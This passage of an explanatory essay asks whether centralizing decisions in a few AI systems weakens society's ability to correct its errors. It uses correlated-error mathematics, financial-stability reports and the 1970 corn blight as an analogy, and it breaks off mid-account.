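# Centralized AI decision-making and society's ability to correct its errors

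## How does a society find and correct its mistakes?

Societal error correction is the process by which a society detects a mistaken decision, informs someone who can act, and reverses the decision. Elections, courts, newspapers, auditors and complaints desks do part of this work. Much of it also happens informally, as when a nurse queries a dose or a shopkeeper refused by one bank goes to another. Centralized AI decision-making means that one or a few AI systems make or heavily shape decisions that many separate people used to make. Whether this weakens a society's ability to correct itself is as much a question about economics and administration as about technology, and people argued over versions of it long before AI systems existed.

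A society's mistakes include both slips and harmful rules. A clerk may misread someone's income, or a whole office may faithfully apply a rule that was harmful from the start or became harmful when conditions changed. Harmful rules are usually harder to catch than slips because everyone is following procedure.

### Three steps and three channels

Suppose a bank has 200 branches, each with a lending officer who decides which local businesses get loans. Head office has told the officers to refuse anyone who earns nothing for part of the year. In a fishing town this is a mistake, because boat owners earn nothing in winter but would repay reliably every summer.

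To correct a mistake, someone first has to notice it, which means seeing the consequences and having something to compare them with. Wrongful refusals are hard to notice. A bank finds out that it should not have made a loan when the borrower defaults, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's accounts don't show which refusals were wrong. A loan officer may notice only because the refused boat owner is a neighbour, or because a colleague in the next harbour ignored the rule behind the refusal and collected every payment.

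The news then has to reach someone with authority over the rule. This requires a way to report upwards, a messenger who does not expect punishment, and a recipient with some reason to listen. The messenger must also be able to communicate the knowledge. An officer can write "Winter income means nothing here" in an email, but may not be able to convey a feel for which skipper will pay, because that is partly tacit knowledge, which its holder can use but cannot fully put into words.

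Last, someone has to reverse the decision. This requires the power to change the rule, a workable alternative, and a cost that the bank will bear. Speed matters too, because a new rule is little use to an owner who has already sold the boat. Doing one step well does not make up for doing another badly, since a bank that spots every wrongful refusal but reverses only one in ten leaves the other nine uncorrected.

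Three channels support these steps: redundancy, local knowledge and dissent. Redundancy means having more than one person, office or system able to do or check the same task. Two hundred officers will differ over similar applicants, and their disagreement suggests that somebody is wrong, though it is a much less useful sign if they all tend to make the same mistake. The bank can also fall back on other officers if one fails. Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about their particular circumstances, and it matters most for noticing mistakes. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in this scattered form. Dissent is open disagreement with a decision, including complaint, appeal, refusal and whistleblowing. It alerts those in charge to a problem and, when enough people join in, puts pressure on them to act. In practice the channels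 overlap: a boat owner who appeals is supplying local knowledge, and an offer from a second bank strengthens the appeal.

### Getting rid of bad rulers and bad policies

The philosopher Karl Popper based his theory of democracy on the assumption that both rulers and voters would make mistakes. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had all asked who should rule. He wanted to ask instead how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He considered democracy the best answer so far because a majority can dismiss the government, though he did not claim that the majority would usually be right. In his view, voters are qualified to judge a party because they have felt the effects of its time in power.

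For policies, Popper recommended piecemeal social engineering. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes it, reformers change one institution at a time, watch what happens, and keep adjusting. If they change many institutions at once, they cannot work out which change caused which effect. Popper also argued that plans to remake a whole society concentrate power, which discourages public criticism and so deprives the planners of feedback they need.

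The bank could follow this advice by lifting its rule in ten fishing towns and comparing repayments there with those elsewhere. If it imposes a new rule on all 200 branches overnight, it has no branch left to compare with. But it is easier to tell piecemeal from wholesale reform afterwards than at the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Popper wrote his main political books, he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

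Popper's work also offers less support than it appears to for the view that more deciders always means better correction. He preferred two-party systems to proportional representation because, he argued, coalition partners share the blame and voters cannot tell whom to dismiss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that divided government in the United States, a two-party country, blurs responsibility in much the same way. That objection counts against Popper's preferred constitution but supports his premise that people can hold someone to account only if they can tell who was responsible. By that premise, 200 officers who each follow their own unwritten habits may be harder to hold to account than one head office with a written rule.

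### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked the narrower question of how firms and other organizations recover once they have begun to deteriorate. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Economists had relied on exit. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article written around the book's fiftieth anniversary, Hirschman quoted Milton Friedman as an example of the profession's neglect of voice. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman restated the book's case that voice should complement exit, and sometimes replace it, when firms and public services decline.

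The boat owner can use exit by applying to a rival bank, or voice by appealing to head office. If a rival lends, the owner has a remedy without needing anyone's permission, and a rival that profits from such loans shows the first bank that it has been turning down good business. If every rival refuses for the same reason, exit no longer helps and only voice can correct the mistake.

*Taking Voice Seriously* predicts that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but respond less in between. If the same holds for lending, a system that nobody can escape may not be bad for borrowers, since it might provoke loud and effective complaint. A system that the richest customers can pay to avoid might not. It is uncertain how far this applies to banks, because a rejected applicant is hardly a member of the bank and has no vote in it.

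### Distributed and centralized networks

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought these themes to AI in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. Harari defines a dictatorship as "a centralized information network, lacking strong self-correcting mechanisms" (p. 119, quoted in Words on the Line's *A Way with Words, Part 3*, 2024), and a democracy as a distributed network that has such mechanisms. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, Harari explains that in a dictatorship information flows to one hub and orders flow out of it. In a democracy, companies, associations and private individuals make most decisions without permission from the capital, and much of their information never passes through it. The self-correcting mechanisms are elections, courts and free media. Harari insists that all three are needed, because a ruler who controls the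 courts and the press can hold an election every four years and win each one with 90 per cent of the vote.

The definition joins two properties, centralization and lack of correction, and much of the argument about AI concerns whether they must occur together. Harari says the Soviet Union collapsed because the people at the centre could not process so much information fast enough, made bad decisions, and had no means of correcting them. AI might remove the first difficulty, since data that overwhelms an official can improve a model. Harari takes this possibility seriously, and had already told National Geographic (2018) that it was "overly optimistic" to suppose that distributed systems win under all conditions. But he argues that AI is fallible too, so a central AI with nothing to correct it will sooner or later make a terrible mistake. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a 2026 review by Robinson,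 adds that if AI displaces every other source of information, nothing is left to expose the gaps in what it has learned.

Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* criticizes Harari for tending to extrapolate bad news and assume that nobody develops checks or countermeasures. It also disputes his Roman history. Harari stresses the Republic's inadequate information networks, but the reviewer points out that Julius Caesar used rather good ones to send war commentaries home from Gaul for nine years, which eased his way to dictatorship. The Roman case is a fair warning that a free flow of information does not by itself correct a society's mistakes. The complaint about missing countermeasures is more serious, because Harari assumes there will be no correcting mechanism, and whether engineers, regulators or rival firms will supply one is an open question.

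Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* (2025), another review, objects that Harari credits AI with agency and intent it does not have. This objection matters less here, because a scoring formula with no aims can repeat one mistake in 200 branches if nobody checks it.

### Three meanings of "centralized"

Harari's contrast is about where decisions are made, which is only part of what "centralized" can mean with AI. Suppose the bank dismisses its 200 lending officers and has head office run a single model that scores every application. One authority now decides for all the bank's customers. The bank loses the officers' disagreements, along with whatever they knew about winter fishing, unless somebody recorded it in the data. But mistakes are now simple to reverse, because one office has the power to change the model and everyone knows which office it is.

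Suppose that rival banks buy the same model. No single authority decides for all of them, since they have separate directors, compete for customers, and could each drop the model at any time. The boat owner is still refused at every bank. This is algorithmic monoculture, in which decision-makers use the same algorithm for all or most decisions of one kind. The industry would still count as a distributed network on Harari's definition, which is a good reason not to rely on that definition alone. Mistakes are also harder to correct than they were inside one bank, because nobody has authority over the whole industry, and a manager who sees every competitor refusing the same applicants may take that as confirmation that the refusals are right.

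The banks might respond by commissioning different models. If the developers build all of them on one foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model that underlies many separate products), or train them on records from one credit-data company, the banks have a shared dependence, meaning that seemingly separate systems rely on the same supplier, data or infrastructure. The models will give different results for many applicants, so the banks regain some redundancy. But a fault in the supplier's data can affect every bank on the same day, and neither the borrower nor the branch manager can easily see that the refusals have a common source.

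A remedy for one of these situations can fail to fix another. Breaking up a dominant bank does not reduce algorithmic monoculture if the successor banks all keep its model. Requiring every bank to use a different model would still allow one supplier to provide all the models.

### The worry, and the case against it

The worry about centralized AI is really a chain of claims, and evidence could count against any of them.

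1. A few AI systems, or many products built on a few foundation models, handle a large and growing share of some kind of decision. Surveys and procurement records can show whether this is so.
2. These systems err on the same cases, so that a second application or a second opinion rescues fewer people than it used to. The claim fails if rival models disagree about as often as loan officers did.
3. A central system lacks some of what people on the spot knew, and organizations stop gathering that knowledge once those people have gone. The test is whether a model with good data still does worse in unusual places, such as the fishing town.
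4. Objections reach someone who can act less often than before. Complaint and appeal records from before and after automation bear on this.
5. Human oversight, meaning an arrangement in which a person can review, stop or reverse an AI system's decision, does not fill the gap. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors that researchers have planted.
6. The safeguards that organizations could realistically adopt do not restore what they have lost.

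The worry can hold even if some of these claims are weaker than others. The second, third and fourth describe damage to redundancy, local knowledge and dissent, and any one of these kinds of damage could be harmful alone. If the first claim is false, the harm stays small. If the fifth or sixth is false, organizations can repair much of it.

An equally important counterargument is that one system can make fewer errors than the people it replaces, and that its errors can be easier to find and fix. Some of the 200 officers are prejudiced, some are tired by the end of the week, and few write down their real reasons. To show that one of them turns away good applicants from a particular neighbourhood, an auditor would have to find a pattern in a few dozen files. With a single model, the auditor can submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the address. Once the bank corrects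 the model, every branch has the correction, whereas retraining 200 people takes longer and works less well.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, loan officers wrongly refuse 100, and half of those get loans by appealing or going to a rival bank. The other 50 go without. With a shared model whose wrong refusals are never corrected, borrowers as a group would be better off if it wrongly refused 40 and worse off if it wrongly refused 60. In general, the number of errors that remain is *e*(1 − *c*), where *e* is the number of errors made and *c* is the share corrected, so a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh a complete loss of correction.

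The sum leaves out who bears the errors, and every bank in the country may refuse the same 40 people. It also treats *e* as fixed. A model that wrongly refused 40 applicants in the year the banks adopted it may wrongly refuse 200 a few years later, after a change in fishing quotas has moved the season. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so the banks' accounts will not show the increase.

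## How many decisions already pass through a few AI systems?

Most published figures count organizations that use AI, and calculating a share of decisions from them requires several more numbers. Suppose that banks using AI in lending receive 60 per cent of a country's loan applications, that a model's score settles the outcome in half of those cases, and that one supplier's model produces 40 per cent of those decisive scores. That model then decides 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 per cent of all applications. If the score settled every case and the same supplier provided 90 per cent of scores, the share would be 54 per cent, even though the number of banks using AI would be the same.

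The middle number depends on how much authority the bank gives the system. If a lending officer reads an AI summary of the boat owner's accounts and then makes up their own mind, the system has given advice. If the officer may overrule the system's score but hardly ever does, it has given a recommendation that people usually follow. If the refusal goes out without anyone looking at it, the decision is automatic. Only records of officers' decisions can separate the first two cases, because a bank's written procedures don't show whether officers overrule one score in three or one in a thousand. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) makes a related distinction between a system that generates information for review and one with authority to start transactions or alter business records. In the second case, a wrong output can do damage before anyone has read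 it.

### One authority, one system

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would transform half of its sectors, services and processes within two years through agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves. The Cabinet approved a strategy for this in November, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). It also endorsed FedAI, a shared platform that will give government bodies AI models and tools. Two days later the government announced the platform's first 17 national and international partners.

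Most of this is still a plan. FedAI has Cabinet approval and partners, and an AI assistant for government services called mira is due in March 2027. The two-year period runs until spring 2028, and the 50 per cent is a target for that date, not a count of services that agents run today. The target is also hard to interpret, because sectors, services and processes are different units. An agent that sorts incoming post and an agent that rules on benefit claims could each count as one transformed process, though a sorting mistake is much less likely to leave someone unable to pay their rent.

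The strategy also aims to train 80,000 federal employees in AI, cut the time that government operations take by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. The accuracy target could help with error correction, because officials have to count errors to show that they have met it. If a ministry gets 10 per cent of its cases wrong now, a 90 per cent improvement might mean getting 1 per cent wrong. Somebody has to check a sample of cases by some means other than the system to know either figure.

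In Gokulan's account, officials talk a good deal about speed but don't mention human control. Sheikh Mohammed described AI as an executive partner in government operations, which suggests that it will do more than advise but leaves open whether an official will approve each decision. None of the targets Gokulan lists concerns human review, appeals or reversing decisions.

It is also unclear how far FedAI will centralize the technology itself. Government bodies will be able to share tools, which saves money but lets a fault in one ministry's tool spread to others. However, 17 partners could supply quite different models. The strategy calls for at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems to run on secure government infrastructure, so the government would depend less on outside hosts and more on its own.

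Inside companies, head offices were taking over local decisions before people talked about AI agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, revisit Hayek's 1945 examples of things only a person on the spot would know, such as which lorries are travelling half empty and where there is surplus stock. They argue that Walmart can now reverse the local shopkeeper's advantage. At its Data Café in Bentonville, machine learning systems analyse detailed sales data from the tills, so a distant executive can learn what a shopkeeper used to know about customers' tastes. This is good evidence that information has moved to headquarters, but weaker evidence that decisions have, since a head office can hold the data and still let each shop choose its stock.

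Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research on rising concentration across industries, meaning that a few firms make a larger share of the sales. Some of this research, from 2008, connects the trend with information technology. Concentration can centralize decisions indirectly. When a chain with central ordering replaces a hundred independent shops, one office makes choices that a hundred shopkeepers used to make, and it can do this with an ordinary database. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model predicts larger firms and less freedom for local managers as AI improves, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with those predictions. But researchers were already studying rising concentration in 2008, so it did not start with foundation models and might have continued without them.

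### The same algorithm in many firms

AI use is spreading among European businesses. In Eurostat's surveys, 8 per cent of EU firms reported using some form of AI in 2023 and 13 per cent in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. The figure for 2025 was about 20 per cent. In Denmark and Sweden, the share was already above 25 per cent in 2024, while adoption was much lower in southern and eastern Europe.

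These percentages can overstate or understate how much firms use AI. The surveys count any firm that uses at least one AI technology for any purpose, so a company that translates its emails with AI counts as much as one that lets a model choose its staff. They also miss some use, because employees may be using AI tools that their employer has never officially adopted, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out.

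Banks appear to have adopted AI quickly after a slow start. In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) described AI adoption by European financial companies as "in the early stages", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). By March 2026 many British financial firms no longer thought of AI as marginal and were working out how to build it into live, core processes, according to a contributor to Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026). Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which the ECB published in November, found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, as summarized in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

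The most detailed survey that Cecchetti and colleagues present covers 85 EU banks in spring 2023, when most were neither using AI nor planning to in the short term. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the survey was unlikely to be accurate by autumn 2025, though they add that figures from 2024 looked similar. The survey is still useful for showing which kinds of AI banks used. Banks that did use AI relied mainly on regression and decision trees, established statistical methods for scoring or sorting cases based on past ones. Very few used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

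A bank can fit a decision tree to its own repayment records, so two banks that both report using decision trees may refuse loans to quite different people. The survey is therefore not evidence of algorithmic monoculture among banks. Large language models make monoculture more likely, because few banks could build their own.

It is also unclear how much authority financial firms give these systems. Asset managers mainly use AI to advise, or at most to recommend, while people make the investment decisions. A few investment funds advertise their use of AI, usually as part of systematic strategies, but Cecchetti and colleagues report that these funds have performed no better or worse than their peers. In a 2024 survey by the EU's insurance regulator, half of insurers used AI in non-life business and 24 per cent in life insurance. Those figures don't show whether the AI was pricing policies, deciding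 claims or handling customer calls.

The ECB paper offers one sign of a shift from advice towards action. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its chatbot, Claude. EconoTimes reports that automation made up 27 per cent of task-oriented interactions on Claude.ai in January 2025 and 39 per cent in August. That is a large change in seven months, but it concerns one company's product, and a user who has Claude write an entire cover letter has automated a task without handing over a decision about anyone else.

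### Different products, shared suppliers

There is wider agreement that firms and governments depend on the same few suppliers. The ECB warns in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that private firms and public authorities rely heavily on "a small cluster of third-party providers". Its paper on AI refers more specifically to a concentrated group of companies that supply AI models and cloud services. It also finds that institutions can face shared risks from the same technology even when they use it for different tasks. A fault in one foundation model could then disrupt fraud checks at one bank and credit scores at another, and neither bank would have much reason to check with the other.

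Costs partly explain why a few companies build AI models and others rent them. Cecchetti and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, two earlier models from OpenAI and Google, each cost more than $100 million to train, while customers pay very little per use. Central banks and other official institutions also buy or subscribe to ready-made foundation models, then adjust them with their own data and run them in a controlled internal environment. This protects confidential information, but any weakness in the original model may survive the adjustment.

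A bank can also depend on a shared AI provider without using any AI itself. The ECB paper notes that financial institutions are exposed through the companies they do business with. If most of a bank's business borrowers rely on the same AI provider and that provider fails, their incomes may drop in the same week, and the bank will have trouble with many loans it had treated as separate risks.

Cecchetti and colleagues ranked the features of AI that could make financial crises more likely or worse. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, provider concentration second, and the widespread use of similar models third.

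Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen examined the same problem from the insurer's side in *The AI resilience challenge*, published in November 2026. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), describes the concern as "seemingly independent AI systems" with shared underlying weaknesses. The report distinguishes concentration from correlation, according to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026). Concentration is shared dependence on a common provider, so that one disruption there affects many organizations. Correlation means that systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision logic, even if they share no supplier and nothing has broken down. For example, two unrelated developers might each train a credit model on records in which a winter without income usually came before a default. Both models would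 refuse the boat owner while working as designed.

Correlation is harder to find because there is no outage to investigate. Zurich expects it to appear in claims, complaints, regulatory action or litigation spread across separate organizations. An insurer that covers many of those organizations may be among the first to see the pattern, so insurers could themselves help correct errors.

The report also sorts AI risks into four groups by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The first group is limited, understandable losses, which ordinary insurance can in principle cover. The second is losses that have identifiable causes but can hit many companies at once. The third is errors that are hard to understand and for which responsibility is unclear. The fourth is systemic risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone could determine beforehand.

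The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Insurers see many failures, but they also have a financial interest in selling insurance. As Business Quarter notes, the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. It suggests that rising premiums and new policy exclusions could be early warnings of unmanageable risk. According to a Reuters report that Cueto cites, as of August 2026 insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, and were not adding exclusions.

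Zurich's main example of a shared dependence, which did not involve AI, is a faulty 2024 update to a cybersecurity product that disabled about 8.5 million devices around the world. Each device needed manual repair, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, even though a single error with a single source should be the easiest kind to correct. The damage from a mistake can be slow to undo even when people know who is responsible for the mistake and have the power to stop it.

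### Missing measurements

Growing use and a small group of suppliers are well supported. The size of the share is not: the figures above don't establish what proportion of loans, job applications or benefit claims a few AI systems now decide. The ECB paper calls for better data on AI use, and its authors caution that existing surveys differ too much in their definitions, populations and questions for direct comparison. Cecchetti and colleagues likewise want a clearer picture of how much the financial sector uses AI. To test whether a few systems handle a large share of some kind of decision, researchers would need at least the following:

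- The number of decisions of each kind in which an AI system takes part. A survey that counts firms gives a bank with ten million customers the same weight as one with ten thousand.
- How often staff depart from what the system recommends, and how long they spend on a case before agreeing with it.
- The foundation model, cloud host and data source beneath each product. Zurich advises organizations to map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, and until they do, a bank may not know that it and its rival are renting the same model.
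- How many people who could still do the work without the system remain on the staff.
- How often systems from different suppliers get the same case wrong.

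## Why does it matter whether failures are independent?

How much a second lending officer helps a bank catch mistakes depends on how often both officers get the same cases wrong. Suppose each officer gets one case in ten wrong, and the second assesses every application without seeing the first's answer. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the second officer will be right in 90 per cent of the cases that the first got wrong. Head office can then review the cases where they disagree. If the second officer is an exact copy of the first, it will repeat every mistake and the two will never disagree.

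The correlation between two officers' errors, written *r*, is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If *r* is 0.5, the second officer exposes only 45 per cent of the first one's mistakes. The officers disagree on 9 per cent of applications, compared with 18 per cent if their errors were independent. Head office might see fewer disputes and wrongly conclude that its officers had improved.

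### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about when a group judges better than its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a group choosing between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. If each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

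If three judges err independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78 per cent of the time. For eleven such judges, the chances that six or more are right add up to about 92 per cent. Eleven copies of one judge always vote the same way, so their majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

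The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each of eleven judges is right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 8 per cent of the time.

Condorcet's assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and they doubt the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. The bank's officers, for example, all read the same kind of credit file, so a misleading file misleads many of them at once and their errors are not independent. If we look only at boat owners' files, each officer's remaining errors might well be unrelated. But an officer who trusts the winter figures may be right on only 30 per cent of those files, and then the majority of a bigger panel is more likely to be wrong.

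### The effective number of decision-makers

A standard formula from statistics covers partial correlation. Suppose that *n* officers each estimate the boat owner's yearly income and head office takes the average. Each estimate misses the true figure by some amount, and the average squared miss is σ². Every pair of officers has errors with correlation *r*. The expected square of their combined error is then

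*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²

where *n*σ² comes from the officers' own errors and the rest from the *n*(*n* − 1) pairings between them. Dividing by *n*² gives the expected squared error of the average:

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* fully independent officers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of decision-makers, which is how many fully independent judges would give the same error reduction:

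*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, a hundred judges are worth 100 / 50.5, or about two.

| Correlation of errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However large the group, its effective number never exceeds 1/*r*. Each officer's error can be split into a shared part, perhaps from a credit file they all read, and a private part. When head office averages the estimates, the private parts tend to cancel, but the shared part remains no matter how many officers it asks. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 officers to 1,000 adds almost nothing, while cutting the correlation to 0.1 makes the original 100 equivalent to about nine independent officers.

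This doesn't automatically favour people over machines. Two hundred officers with the same training and rulebook might have errors correlated at 0.3, which would make them equivalent to 3.3 independent judges. Five AI models with errors correlated at 0.1 would be equivalent to 3.6. Counting members doesn't show which group is more diverse, so researchers have to measure the correlation between rival AI models.

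The formula assumes that all the judges are equally good and equally correlated, and it is about averages, so it can be a poor guide to majority votes. Even a modest correlation can make a majority much less accurate if the errors fall on the same cases. Suppose three judges decide ten cases. In four cases all three are right, and in the other six only one is right, with each judge being the one who is right in two of them. Each judge is right six times out of ten, and their errors have a correlation of only about 0.17. Under the formula they are equivalent to 2.25 independent judges, yet their majority is right in only four cases out of ten, which is worse than any one of them alone.

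### Who has to say yes

What happens after a loan is refused depends on how the decision-makers are organized. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how an organization's structure combines those errors. They compared two extremes. In a polyarchy, any unit can accept a project by itself, so a project that one unit rejects can be taken to another. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level. Competing banks form a polyarchy for borrowers, while a bank whose regional office must confirm every branch's approval is a hierarchy.

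Suppose a unit accepts good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3. If acceptance by either of two independent units is enough, a good project is rejected only when both reject it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both must accept, a good project is accepted with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. By the same arithmetic, a bad project is accepted with probability 0.51 under the first rule and 0.09 under the second.

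| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Either of two independent units may accept | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Both of two independent units must accept | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Two of three independent units must accept | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Two units running the same model, either rule | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Having more deciders can also increase some errors. With three competing banks, 99 per cent of good borrowers get a loan, but so do 66 per cent of bad ones, because they can keep applying until a bank approves them. Out of 100 good and 100 bad applicants, adding a second bank to the first produces 16 more good loans and 21 more bad ones. That is worthwhile if a good loan gains more than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses. If it gains less, requiring both banks to approve is better than relying on one, because it prevents 21 bad loans and loses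 only 16 good ones.

When both units run the same model, this choice makes no difference. The boat owner who goes from one bank to the next gets the same answer for the same reason, as does a job applicant whose second employer uses the same hiring software as the first. Requiring two approvals doesn't help either, because the regional office's copy of the model will reach the same decision as the branch's copy. The banks could lower the model's pass mark to approve more good borrowers, but that would add no new information about which borrowers are good.

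A shared model could still beat independent units if it were good enough. One that accepted 97 per cent of good projects and 40 per cent of bad ones would accept more good projects and fewer bad ones than the pair of competing banks. But the table shows that adding another copy of the same model does not provide the benefits of a second opinion.

Committees can reduce both kinds of error, as the row for three units shows, but three evaluations cost more than one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed that trade-off in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, and worked out the best size for each kind of organization and how much agreement a committee should require. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), they studied the power to appoint managers and found that managers' quality varies more over time in a more centralized system. A very capable person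 at the centre improves appointments everywhere and, by the same reasoning, a poor one makes them worse everywhere, so centralization could raise average quality and still produce worse bad years.

### The price of a spare

The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review* with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder. The pilot later explained that other features of the aircraft had compensated. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this redundancy made it both reliable and adaptable. He was criticizing administrative reformers' habit of treating any duplication or overlap between government agencies as waste. If two agencies can each do a job, the public still gets the service when one of them fails.

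Backup systems can make outages much rarer if their failures are independent. If two systems each fail on one day in 100, independently, they both fail on one day in 10,000. But if both draw power from a supply that fails on one day in 1,000, the public loses the service on about one day in 900. The shared supply causes most of these outages, so a third system plugged into it would hardly help.

Reformers are right that duplication costs money. Suppose a second officer's reading costs the bank £20 per application. For 10,000 applications, 1,000 of which the first officer got wrong, the bill is £200,000. If the two officers' errors are independent, the second officer exposes 900 mistakes, at about £220 each. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second officer exposes only 450, at about £440 each. The bank also has to settle every disagreement, including those in which the second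 officer is wrong. Running a copy of the same model a second time costs almost nothing but exposes no mistakes, and a bank that counts checks instead of caught errors could easily think this is good value.

### The corn that shared a mother

American agriculture had the same problem in 1970, with a crop instead of a model. A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears lower down. To produce hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines together and must stop the female line from pollinating itself. Companies used to do this by sending workers through the fields to pull off the female line's tassels. This took a lot of labor, because all the corn in the Corn Belt was hybrid by the end of the 1930s, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

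Breeders found a way around this in a Texas variety whose plants produced no working pollen. The trait lies in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a plant inherits it from its mother. A company that bred Texas cytoplasm into its female line no longer needed workers to pull off the tassels. A gene from the father restored fertility in the seed the company sold, so farmers' fields still pollinated normally. Companies preferred Texas cytoplasm to other sources of male sterility because the sterility did not break down in hot weather, as Shike explains in *When the Corn Died*. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the US corn crop contained it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

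Farmers could not easily have seen this, because companies bred many hybrids from different inbred lines and sold them under many names. Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, wrote in spring 1970 that despite this variety "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". A farmer who bought hybrids from three companies to spread the risk had probably bought the same cytoplasm from all of them.

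Southern corn leaf blight was a minor fungal disease in the United States until a new strain, race T, emerged. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* reports that race T produces a poison, T-toxin, which acts on a protein called URF13 in Texas-cytoplasm corn. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* explains that a single gene made the plants both male-sterile and susceptible to the new strain. Breeders wanted the male sterility, and in spreading it across the country they also spread the susceptibility.

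#### Warnings that did not stop it

Jack Doyle described earlier warnings in a 1985 book chapter, available online as Webgrower's *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (2001). Philippine breeders reported in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was ravaging hybrids with Texas cytoplasm. Donald Duvick of the seed company Pioneer replied in 1965 that nobody had noticed these hybrids being more susceptible in the United States, and suggested that the Philippine environment might be responsible. Hooker had tested the same inbred lines in Illinois in 1963 and found no difference in susceptibility, because the tests did not include race T. Hooker's group did not publish that result.

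In 1968 Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist in Wisconsin, found the weakness through a different disease. He noticed that yellow leaf blight was badly damaging the female rows in seed fields but hardly affecting the male rows beside them. He and a colleague, Deane Arny, planted inbreds that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. That autumn Worf told a meeting of seed producers that they should go back to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The trade's chief distributor of inbred seed asked him whether he knew what he was saying.

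This was good local knowledge and open dissent, and it reached the people who could act, but they had a strong commercial reason not to. One company, Funk Brothers, did notice in 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable, and it switched its production back to an older kind.

#### The epidemic and the recovery

Race T moved north from Florida early in 1970 and reached Minnesota by late August. In warm, damp weather it could kill susceptible plants within 10 to 14 days. On 1 August, the US Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record crop, although the blight had already ruined millions of acres in the south-east. In Indiana, a young Pioneer scientist named Terry Williams had given his father enough seed to plant 15 acres of a new hybrid that Pioneer had not yet put into Texas cytoplasm. Shike reports that the field stood out so clearly that farmers drove over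 to ask what the family had done differently.

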